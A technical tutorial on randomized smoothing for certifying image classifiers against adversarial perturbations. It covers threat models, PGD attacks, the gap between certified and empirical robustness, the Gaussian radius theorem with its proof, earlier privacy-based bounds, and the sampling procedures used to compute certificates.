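# Randomised certification of neural networks and the gap between certified and empirical robustness

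## Certificates, attacks and the gap between them

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for people to see. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Randomised certification, usually called randomized smoothing, is a way to prove that no such example exists close to a given input. It runs an ordinary network, the base classifier $f$, on many copies of the input with random noise added, and returns the most common class. This procedure defines a new classifier, the smoothed classifier $g$. The more often the top class comes up, the larger the distance within which $g$ provably keeps its answer, with a small, known chance that the calculation is wrong. The share of test images for which the proof succeeds is usually well below the share that survives actual attacks. This difference is the certification gap,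 and we cannot tell from its size alone whether the proofs or the attacks are too weak.

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in limits on their sensitivity, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace adversarial examples to two groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues treated evading a classifier as a minimisation problem, while Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the name. An adversarial example is a worst case, and random noise of the same size rarely causes a misclassification, so testing on ordinary noisy images does not reveal how exposed a network is.

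### Threat models and norms

A claim of robustness must state what the attacker may do, which is called the threat model. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, assumes an attacker who knows the network's architecture and all its parameters and may submit any input within a fixed distance of the original. This distance is measured by a norm, which gives the size of a change. An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any one of these numbers. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

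Most published attack results use a few standard radii. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes them from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models. They are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets every coordinate move by up to eight brightness levels at once. An ℓ2 radius instead limits the combined size of the changes across all coordinates. An ℓ2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 levels, ten by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which gave smoothing its standard guarantee.

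Accuracies under different norms are not comparable, even on the same images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so an ℓ∞ perturbation that moves each one by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, more than three times the usual ℓ2 radius. Both norms also leave out changes that a person would consider trivial. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certification does not yet deliver security, and point out that a rotated or shifted image is unlikely to fall within a threat model based on these norms.

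### Attacks and adversarial training

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the right label. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an image $x$ with label $y$ and an ℓ∞ radius $r$, it starts from a change $\delta$ of zero, or from a random allowed one, and repeats

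$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta), y))\big).$$

The gradient gives the direction to move each coordinate to increase the loss $L$. The attack moves every coordinate by a fixed step $\eta$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ then moves any coordinate that has changed by more than $r$ back to that limit. The ℓ2 version steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total change to the radius if it is larger.

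Attacks on undefended networks succeed almost at once. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked a standard ImageNet network at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and needed a median of three steps per image. Defended networks are harder to assess because the attack takes thousands of steps to succeed on a few images. When PGD never succeeds on an image, it often ends up cycling through the same few points on the edge of the allowed region. Once it revisits a point, it will repeat the cycle forever, so Doldo and colleagues stop there, which doesn't change the result. But a cycle only proves that this attack will fail with this step size and starting point, and an adversarial example may still exist elsewhere in the region.

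The most successful defence against such attacks is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

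where $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $\theta$ the network's weights. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. If one could solve the inner problem exactly, a small enough loss would guarantee that no allowed change flips the answer. PGD solves it only approximately, so training in fact minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence about gradient attacks, though it cannot exclude an isolated point with a much higher loss, as they acknowledge.

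Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. Bunzel's survey has entries up to 2024, and its most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

Many other defences did far worse than their first evaluations suggested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a single conference and found that seven only made gradients useless to the attacker. Better attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Even if a defence withstands every attack it is tested against, a single untried attack may still break it.

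### Three accuracies

A certificate replaces the search for a bad input with a proof that none exists within the radius. To compare the two approaches, fix one model, one norm, one radius $r$ and one set of test images, and define three quantities:

- True robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and that no allowed change can flip.
- Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which the certification method proves stability at radius $r$.
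- Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack.

The first is what everyone wants to know, and usually nobody can compute it. The other two bracket it. If the model classifies an image correctly and the certificate is valid, no allowed change can flip the answer, so the image counts towards true robust accuracy. If no allowed change can flip an image, then the attack, which tries only allowed changes, cannot flip it either, so the image counts towards empirical robust accuracy. Hence

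$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true} \;\le\; \text{empirical}.$$

The margin is the model's score for the right class minus its best score for any other. An image is robust if the smallest margin anywhere in the allowed region is positive. An attack evaluates the margin at particular points in the region, so the lowest value it finds is an upper bound on this minimum, while a certificate computes a lower bound. If the upper bound is positive and the lower bound is negative, we can't tell from them whether the image is robust.

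Both inequalities require the same model on each side. With smoothing, that model is $g$, so defeating the base classifier $f$ does not directly show that $g$ can be defeated. Smoothing also weakens the first inequality slightly, because it estimates the vote from a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues limit the chance of a false certificate to at most 0.001 per image. In a test set of 10,000 images, the expected number of false certificates is therefore at most ten, or a tenth of a percentage point. For this reason, they call the measured share "approximate" certified accuracy.

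Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly. The method certifies 50 of those 80 at radius $r$, and an attack of size $r$ leaves 65 of them correctly classified. The attack therefore flips 15 images, and another 15 survive it but have no certificate. True robust accuracy lies somewhere between 50% and 65%, and the certification gap of 15 percentage points consists entirely of the 15 undecided images. A stronger attack might flip five of these and lower the upper figure to 60%, while a tighter proof might certify four more and raise the lower figure to 54%. The gap would then be six points, although the model would not have changed.

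Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, give a real example in which only the certification method varies. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to have a small Lipschitz bound (a limit on how much its output can change per unit of change in its input) and tested it on 200 images at an ℓ2 radius of 8/255. PGD left 145 of the images (72.5%) correctly classified. Four methods of certifying the network all gave lower figures, which differed widely from one another.

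| Method | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| SDP-CROWN, their own method | 63.5% (127 images) | 18 images |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds | 47.5% (95 images) | 50 images |
| BICCOS | 6% (12 images) | 133 images |
| α-CROWN | 2.5% (5 images) | 140 images |

α-CROWN passes linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer, and BICCOS refines those bounds by splitting the problem into cases and adding constraints. Someone who saw only the α-CROWN row would probably conclude that the network is fragile, yet at least 127 of the 200 images are safe at this radius. The training favoured the first two methods, so the ranking need not carry over to other networks. The radius is also tiny: on the usual scale from 0 to 1, it pays for moving a single coordinate by eight levels.

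The names of these quantities vary between papers. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of inputs that a verifier can prove robust, whereas leaderboards use "robust accuracy" for the share that survives an attack. The first is a lower bound on the true value and the second is an upper bound, so it helps to check which one a paper reports.

### Complete, incomplete and probabilistic certification

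The undecided images exist because most certification methods can fail to certify an input that is robust. Li and colleagues call a verification method complete if its failure to verify an input guarantees that an adversarial example exists near that input. When an incomplete method fails, either the input is not robust or the method's bounds are too loose. An incomplete method is still sound, meaning that any input it certifies is robust.

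A complete method would close the gap, but complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the most common kind of unit. In the worst case, the known methods take time exponential in the size of the network. Li and colleagues also report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would.

In practice, time limits make complete tools behave like incomplete ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest in which a tool earns ten points for proving a property or finding a counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. It scores zero if it runs out of time or returns "unknown". The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one claiming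 a violation has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but real networks run on rounded numbers, so even this check can depend on the software when a case is very close to the boundary.

Certification methods can be deterministic or probabilistic, whether or not they are complete. A deterministic method never certifies an input that is not robust, while a probabilistic method may do so with a small probability fixed in advance. That probability is over the method's own random draws and applies to any input. Randomized smoothing is probabilistic and incomplete, but it makes no assumptions about the base classifier, and Cohen and colleagues could apply it to full-size ImageNet networks when no other certified defence had yet worked on ImageNet.

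### Stability and correctness

A certificate proves that the answer stays the same throughout a region, whether or not the answer is right. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that returns the same class for every input. Every input gets a certificate, but on a test set with ten equally common classes, the classifier's certified accuracy would be 10%.

They also argue that a certified input may itself be the product of an attack. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently, and the model could be right about that input and wrong about the certified one. They conclude that a certificate cannot be used to tell whether anyone has tampered with an input, and that users who assume it can may drop other protections.

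A certificate carries some information about a possibly altered input when the attacker's limit is known. Suppose the attacker can change an input by at most $\varepsilon$, and the input that arrives has a valid certificate with a radius larger than $\varepsilon$. The original input then lies inside the certified region and would have received the same class, so any tampering did not change the answer. That answer may still be wrong, and an operator who never sees the original has to assume that the attacker stayed within $\varepsilon$.

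Certified accuracy counts a certified prediction only if it matches the test set's label. In the example of 100 images, suppose the method also certifies ten of the 20 images that the model misclassifies. Only 50 of its 60 certificates are then for correct predictions, so certified accuracy is still 50%. Without labels, as in deployment, the ten certificates for wrong predictions would be indistinguishable from the rest.

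## How averaging over Gaussian noise yields a certified radius

We can certify a smoothed classifier's prediction if we know how often the base classifier returns its most frequent class on noisy copies of the input and how often it returns the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved a formula that turns these frequencies into a distance from the input within which the prediction cannot change. The network's architecture, weights and training affect the certificate only through these frequencies.

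### The radius theorem

For an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+Z)=c\big), \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $Z$ is a list of $d$ independent random numbers, one for each coordinate, from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expression $\mathbb{P}(f(x+Z)=c)$ is the probability that the base classifier $f$ returns class $c$ on a noisy copy of $x$, and arg max picks the class for which this probability is highest. Call that class $A$ and its probability $p_A$, and let $p_B$ be the probability of the runner-up. The theorem states that $g(x+\delta)=A$ for every change $\delta$ whose ℓ2 norm is smaller than

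$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

$\Phi(s)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below $s$. Its inverse, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, is the point below which a draw falls with probability $p$. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx 2.33$. The distribution is symmetric about 0, so $\Phi^{-1}(1-p)=-\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In effect, $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the vote into a number of standard deviations from an even split.

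With two classes, $p_B = 1-p_A$ and the formula reduces to

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

At a noise level of $\sigma = 0.5$, top-class probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 give radii of 0.64, 1.16 and 1.55. The radius has no upper limit, but each further step requires $f$ to return classes other than $A$ about a tenth as often. The radius becomes infinite only if $p_A = 1$, which would require $f$ to return $A$ almost everywhere, because Gaussian noise can reach every point of the input space.

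The short formula is also valid with more than two classes, because $p_B$ cannot exceed $1-p_A$, but it may understate the radius. If $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.7$ and the other votes are spread over enough classes that $p_B$ is only 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.45 and the short one gives 0.26. With the full formula, the top class doesn't need a majority. At the same $\sigma$, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 give a radius of 0.15.

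The theorem holds for every base classifier, including one that answers at random. Computing $p_A$ exactly is infeasible for a large network, so practitioners use a lower bound estimated from samples, and the resulting radius is valid whenever that bound is. For a fixed $p_A$, the radius grows with $\sigma$, but heavier noise also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers $p_A$.

### The proof for two classes

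For a fixed change $\delta$, the smoothed classifier still returns $A$ at $x+\delta$ if the base classifier $f$ returns $A$ with probability above one half on noisy copies of $x+\delta$. We know only that $f$ returns $A$ with probability at least $p_A$ on noisy copies of $x$, so the proof has to cover every base classifier that meets this bound. We therefore consider the worst case, which is the classifier that returns $A$ least often on noisy copies of $x+\delta$.

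Designing this worst case means choosing which region of the input space to label $A$. The region must contain a share $p_A$ of the Gaussian centred on $x$, and as little as possible of the Gaussian centred on $x+\delta$. Write $\mu_x$ and $\mu_{x+\delta}$ for the densities of the two Gaussians. Including a point $v$ in the region adds $\mu_x(v)$ towards the required share and costs $\mu_{x+\delta}(v)$. The best points to include are therefore those with the lowest ratio of cost to contribution, which is

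$$\frac{\mu_{x+\delta}(v)}{\mu_x(v)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(v-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This expression depends on $v$ only through $\delta\cdot(v-x)$, which measures how far $v$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the change $\delta$. The ratio falls as $v$ moves in the opposite direction, away from the shifted centre. The worst region is therefore a half-space, which consists of everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.

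Among regions that hold the same share of the Gaussian around $x$, none holds less of the Gaussian around $x+\delta$ than the half-space does. Let $t$ be the ratio on the boundary. Any other such region leaves out part of the half-space, with a share $m$ of the Gaussian around $x$, and replaces it with an equal share from beyond the boundary. The points it leaves out have ratios of at most $t$, so removing them subtracts at most $tm$ from its share of the Gaussian around $x+\delta$. The points it adds have ratios of at least $t$, so they add at least $tm$, and the exchange cannot reduce the total.

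The proof of the certified radius uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. The lemma concerns deciding which of two distributions a sample came from, and it identifies the test that detects the second distribution most often at a given rate of false alarms. For two Gaussians that differ only in their centres, this test checks which side of a flat boundary the sample lies on. A base classifier's votes can change between $x$ and $x+\delta$ only to the extent that it can tell noisy images of $x$ from noisy images of $x+\delta$, and no classifier separates them better than a half-space.

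What remains is a calculation in one dimension. Along the direction of $\delta$, the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. For the half-space to contain a share $p_A$ of the Gaussian around $x$, its boundary must lie a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ ahead of $x$. Seen from $x+\delta$, the boundary is closer by $\|\delta\|$. The worst-case probability of $A$ at the shifted point is therefore

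$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This exceeds one half exactly when the expression in the outer brackets is positive, that is, when $\|\delta\| < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Only the length of $\delta$ matters, so the same limit applies in every direction.

For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, the boundary is a distance of 0.64 from $x$. After a change of length 0.4, class $A$ still has at least 68% of the vote for any network with these values. A change of length 0.64 could reduce its share to 50%, so the guarantee covers only shorter changes.

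With more classes, the worst-case classifier has two half-spaces, one at the back labelled $A$ and one at the front labelled $B$. Moving from $x$ to $x+\delta$ lowers the probability of $A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$ and raises that of $B$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. The two probabilities are equal when $\|\delta\|=R$. The general formula has a factor of one half because both probabilities change.

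The formula for the certified radius does not contain the number of coordinates, although the typical length of the noise grows with it. On a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma=0.5$, the noise has a typical ℓ2 length of $0.5\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 28$, while the certified radius at $p_A=0.99$ is 1.16. Nearly all of that length is perpendicular to any particular $\delta$, and only the component along $\delta$ helps mask the perturbation. That component has standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the number of coordinates.

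Cohen and colleagues use a construction to show that the certified radius can grow with image resolution. They start with a smoothed classifier for small images and build one for images of twice the width and height, which first averages each block of two by two pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the new classifier can use twice the noise level and get the same votes. Its certified radius is then twice as large. Copying a change to the small image onto all four pixels of each block also doubles the change's ℓ2 length, so the doubled radius covers these changes exactly as well as before, whereas a fixed radius would cover fewer of them.

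### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues describe their radius as tight because no larger one follows from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. For any change $\delta$ longer than $R$, the worst-case classifier from the proof can be built out of half-spaces so that it has exactly the stated probabilities at $x$ but its smoothed version gives a different answer at $x+\delta$. This construction needs $p_A + p_B \le 1$ so that the two half-spaces don't overlap, and true class probabilities always satisfy this condition. If we know only the two probabilities, we cannot rule this classifier out, so the changes we can certify form exactly an ℓ2 ball of radius $R$.

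The radius is tight in this sense for the worst base classifier consistent with the two probabilities, which may be very different from the network in use. With more information about $f$, it may be possible to certify a larger radius for the same model.

For linear classifiers with two classes, the certified radius is also the true one. Such a classifier computes $w\cdot x+b$ and returns one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Its decision boundary is flat, and the distance from $x$ to it is $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|$. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so more than half of it always falls on the side where $x$ itself lies. Smoothing therefore changes none of the answers, and $g$ is the same classifier as $f$. The top-class probability is

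$$p_A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

and putting this into $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ gives back the distance to the boundary, with $\sigma$ cancelling out. For an input at a distance of 0.8, noise of $\sigma=0.5$ gives $p_A=0.945$, while $\sigma=1$ gives only 0.788. Both lead to a radius of 0.8, and a change just longer than that, made straight towards the boundary, does flip the answer. This works because a linear classifier already is the half-space that the proof identifies as the worst case. Non-linear networks can leave slack, and in an extreme case that Cohen and colleagues construct, $g$ never changes its answer at all although the certified radius is as close to zero as one likes.

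### The same bound without classes

The same radius also follows from a more general result. Let $h$ be any function that maps an input to a number between 0 and 1, and let $\hat h(x)=\mathbb{E}[h(x+Z)]$ be its average over Gaussian noise. Then $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))$ is Lipschitz with constant $1/\sigma$, so moving the input by a distance $r$ changes this value by at most $r/\sigma$. Two groups independently published proofs in 2019.

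Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, work with derivatives. Take $\sigma=1$ and a direction $u$ of length one. The rate at which $\hat h$ changes along $u$ is

$$u\cdot\nabla\hat h(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x+Z)\,(u\cdot Z)\big].$$

Suppose that $\hat h(x)=p$. This fixes the average of $h$ under the noise, so the rate is largest when $h$ is concentrated where $u\cdot Z$ is largest. The maximiser therefore equals 1 on a half-space and 0 elsewhere, the same worst case as before. Its rate of change is $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. By the chain rule, applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to $\hat h$ divides the rate by this quantity, so the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h)$ is at most 1. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, rescaling the input changes this bound to $1/\sigma$.

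Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, instead reduce the general case to the one that Cohen and colleagues had solved. They replace $h$ with a random function $H$ that, at each input $v$, returns 1 with probability $h(v)$ and 0 otherwise. When noise is added to $x$, $H$ returns 1 with probability $\hat h(x)$. The Neyman–Pearson argument also covers random functions with two possible outputs, so it applies to $H$ and gives the bound on $\hat h$.

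Either way, the value after a change $\delta$ satisfies

$$\hat h(x+\delta)\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\hat h(x)\big)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

with a matching upper bound in which the minus sign becomes a plus. How far the average can move depends on where it starts. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a change of length 0.25, an average of 0.5 could fall to 0.31, whereas an average of 0.99 could fall only to 0.97.

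An ordinary Lipschitz bound on $\hat h$ itself limits the certified radius to a fixed multiple of $\sigma$, a limit that the form with $\Phi^{-1}$ avoids. Salman and colleagues also prove an ordinary bound, with a constant of $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma \approx 0.80/\sigma$. Even if $p_A$ were 1 and $p_B$ were 0, two probabilities that each change at that rate could become equal after a distance of $0.63\sigma$, so this bound cannot certify a larger radius. Their sharper inequality implies that the constant can be halved, which doubles the limit to $1.25\sigma$, but any fixed Lipschitz constant leaves a finite limit.

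To recover the radius theorem, let $h_c(v)$ equal 1 if $f(v)=c$ and 0 otherwise. Its average under the noise is the probability of class $c$. Moving the input a distance $r$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}$ of the top class's probability by at most $r/\sigma$ and raises that of any other class by at most $r/\sigma$. The top class therefore remains the most probable while $2r/\sigma$ is less than $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$, which is the condition $r<R$.

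The general statement applies to any output with known limits, whether or not it involves classes, because the output can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a system gives inputs a score between 0 and 100 and its average score under noise of $\sigma=0.5$ is 90, no change to the input of length 0.4 can bring that average below 68. The calculation is the same as in the two-class proof, with a score in place of a vote share. The bound applies only to the average score, so the score on a single input without noise may still change by any amount.

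The outputs also don't have to add up to a fixed total, as class probabilities do. Levine and colleagues use the result for saliency maps, which rate how much each part of an image mattered to a classification. For example, two pixels can have average ratings of 0.9 and 0.5, even though these add up to more than 1. The first pixel then keeps the higher average rating for every change to the image shorter than $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(0.9)-\Phi^{-1}(0.5))$, or 0.32 at $\sigma=0.5$.

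### Earlier and looser bounds

The first guarantee for smoothing came from research on privacy. A randomised computation on a database has differential privacy if changing one record barely alters the probability of any outcome, so that the outcome reveals little about anyone's record. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as a database whose records are its pixels. A computation $M$ on images is then private, with parameters $\beta$ and $\gamma$, if

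$$\mathbb{P}(M(x)\in S)\ \le\ e^{\beta}\,\mathbb{P}(M(x+\delta)\in S)+\gamma$$

for every set of outcomes $S$ and every allowed change $\delta$. They prove that the average of any bounded, non-negative output obeys the same kind of inequality. Their guarantee, like the Lipschitz form, therefore did not depend on classes, and they applied it to average class scores instead of votes.

A known result on privacy says how much Gaussian noise this takes. For changes of ℓ2 length up to $L$ and any $\beta\le 1$, noise of $\sigma = L\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\gamma)}/\beta$ is enough. Applying the inequality once to the top class and once to its rival shows that the prediction cannot change if

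$$p_A > e^{2\beta}p_B + (1+e^{\beta})\gamma.$$

The certified radius is the largest $L$ for which some choice of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ satisfies both conditions.

The privacy guarantee also holds after any later processing, so the noise can be added after the network's first layer, as long as it is scaled to the most that layer can amplify a change in its input. Lecuyer and colleagues certified a large ImageNet classifier without retraining it from scratch by adding the noise inside a small separate network in front of it, which they had trained to reproduce its input. They reached 60% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, while accuracy on unaltered images was 8.5 percentage points lower than the undefended classifier's.

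The bound is far from tight. Cohen and colleagues rewrote it in terms of $p_A$ and $p_B$, which allows a direct comparison. The values below are for two classes and $\sigma=0.5$.

| Top-class probability | Radius of Lecuyer and colleagues | Radius of Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 1.55 |

The left-hand radius hardly grows after 0.99. Since the noise formula requires $\beta\le 1$, the certified radius is at most about $0.57\sigma$, even when the vote is unanimous. The inequality also uses only two parameters to describe how the two noise distributions are related, while the half-space argument uses the ratio of their densities at every point.

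Bai Li, Changyou Chen and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee later in 2018. They used the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how different two distributions are, indexed by a parameter $\alpha$. For two Gaussians whose centres are $\|\delta\|$ apart, it equals $\alpha\|\delta\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Running the same classifier on samples from both distributions cannot increase the divergence, so the two distributions of votes differ by at most this amount. They worked out how large the divergence must be before the most frequent class can change, given $p_A$ and $p_B$. Any change to the input that keeps the divergence below this threshold is safe, and they chose $\alpha$ to maximise the resulting radius. According to Cohen and colleagues, their own radius is much larger than the one from differential privacy and moderately larger than this one.

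### Other kinds of noise

Gaussian noise gives a certified radius in the ℓ2 norm because the ratio of the two noise densities, and hence the worst case, depends only on the Euclidean length of the change to the input. Other distributions suit other threat models. In each case, the method is to bound how much any vote share can change when the centre of the noise moves.

Laplace noise has a density proportional to $e^{-|s|/b}$ in each coordinate, with a sharp peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. It suits the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Shifting the centre by $\delta$ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\|\delta\|_1/b}$, so no class can gain votes by more than this factor. Lecuyer and colleagues certified ℓ1 changes in this way. With two classes, the runner-up stays below one half as long as

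$$\|\delta\|_1 < b\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p_A)}.$$

Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 certifies an ℓ1 radius of 1.38 when $p_A = 0.99$. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation and the same $p_A$ would certify an ℓ2 radius of 1.16, which also holds for ℓ1 changes because the ℓ2 length of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 length. At $p_A = 0.9$, Gaussian noise gives the larger ℓ1 radius, 0.64 compared with 0.57 for Laplace noise.

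Uniform noise also gives a certificate against ℓ1 changes. If the noise in each coordinate is uniform between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, the noisy copies of $x$ fill a cube, and those of $x+\delta$ fill a shifted cube of the same size. The part of each cube outside the other makes up at most $\|\delta\|_1/(2\lambda)$ of its volume. No vote share can change by more than this, so with two classes the prediction stays the same for $\|\delta\|_1 < 2\lambda(p_A-\tfrac12)$. Unlike the Gaussian and Laplace radii, this radius cannot exceed $\lambda$, even when the vote is unanimous.

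For ℓ∞ changes, Lecuyer and colleagues tried to adapt their Gaussian and Laplace bounds but concluded that a practical defence would need tighter ones.

Some threat models limit how many items an attacker may replace but allow any replacement, for example a few words in a text or a few pixels in an image. For text, discrete noise can hide words instead of adding numbers to them. Suppose that each noisy copy of a text hides every word independently with probability 0.9 and that the attacker replaces $k$ words without moving the others. With probability $0.9^k$, the copy hides all the replaced words and is identical to a copy of the original text, so no class's vote share can change by more than $1-0.9^k$. If there are two classes and the top one has 80% of the vote, replacing three words can lower its share by at most 27.1 points, to 52.9%, and the answer is certified. Replacing a fourth could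 lower it by 34.4 points in total, to 45.6%, so the certificate covers at most three replaced words.

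## Computing the certificate by random sampling

Cohen and colleagues estimate the top-class probability $p_A$ by running the base classifier on noisy copies of the input. Their PREDICT algorithm returns only a class and can work with a hundred copies, while CERTIFY also returns a radius and typically uses 100,000. Either can return a false result if the sampled noise happens to be unrepresentative. The user sets the largest acceptable probability of this, $\alpha$, in advance, usually at 0.001.

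### Predicting a class

PREDICT runs $f$ on $n$ noisy copies of the input and counts the votes for each class. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the two highest counts. If both classes were equally probable, each of these $n_A+n_B$ votes would be like a fair coin toss. PREDICT computes the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven, in either direction. If that probability is at most $\alpha$, it returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains.

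With $\alpha=0.001$ and 100 votes shared between two classes, the leading class needs at least 67 votes. With 10,000 votes, it needs just under 52%.

PREDICT uses the same votes to pick the two classes and to test them, which would make many statistical tests too lenient. Kenneth Hung and William Fithian proved that this test remains valid, meaning that when the wrong class leads, it passes the test with probability at most $\alpha$. PREDICT therefore returns a class other than $g(x)$ with probability at most $\alpha$.

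### Certifying a radius

CERTIFY works in four steps:

1. Run $f$ on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and note the most common class.
2. Run $f$ on $n$ fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes $k$ for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound $\underline{p}$ on the probability of that class.
4. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, return the class and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise abstain.

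The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard method from 1934. It sets $\underline{p}$ to the vote probability at which the chance of getting $k$ or more votes out of $n$ is exactly $\alpha$. The bound can exceed the true probability only if the chance of a count at least as high as the one observed was below $\alpha$, which happens in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of runs.

This reasoning assumes that we chose the class before counting the votes. Suppose $f$ splits its votes evenly between two classes, so neither should be certified. For a class named in advance, the bound rises above one half with probability at most $\alpha$. If CERTIFY instead chose the leading class from the same votes, a large enough chance lead for either one would produce a false certificate, and the failure probability could reach $2\alpha$. CERTIFY avoids this by drawing a fresh sample in the second step.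 If the first step picks the wrong class, CERTIFY usually just abstains, because that class will rarely win a clear majority of the second sample.

CERTIFY uses the two-class formula for the radius instead of estimating the runner-up's probability separately, so a class without a majority gets no certificate. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the votes outside the top class usually go to a single runner-up, in which case this shortcut loses little.

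### What the failure probability covers

The probability $\alpha$ refers to the noise drawn in one run on one input. It applies to every input, including one chosen by an attacker, as long as the attacker cannot foresee the noise. It does not cover repeated runs, so someone who ran CERTIFY 1,000 times on the same input and kept the largest radius could have a 63% chance of seeing at least one false certificate.

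The votes must also be independent. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, describe a base classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another class after that. CERTIFY could finish within the first million calls and certify the first class, even though every later call would return the second.

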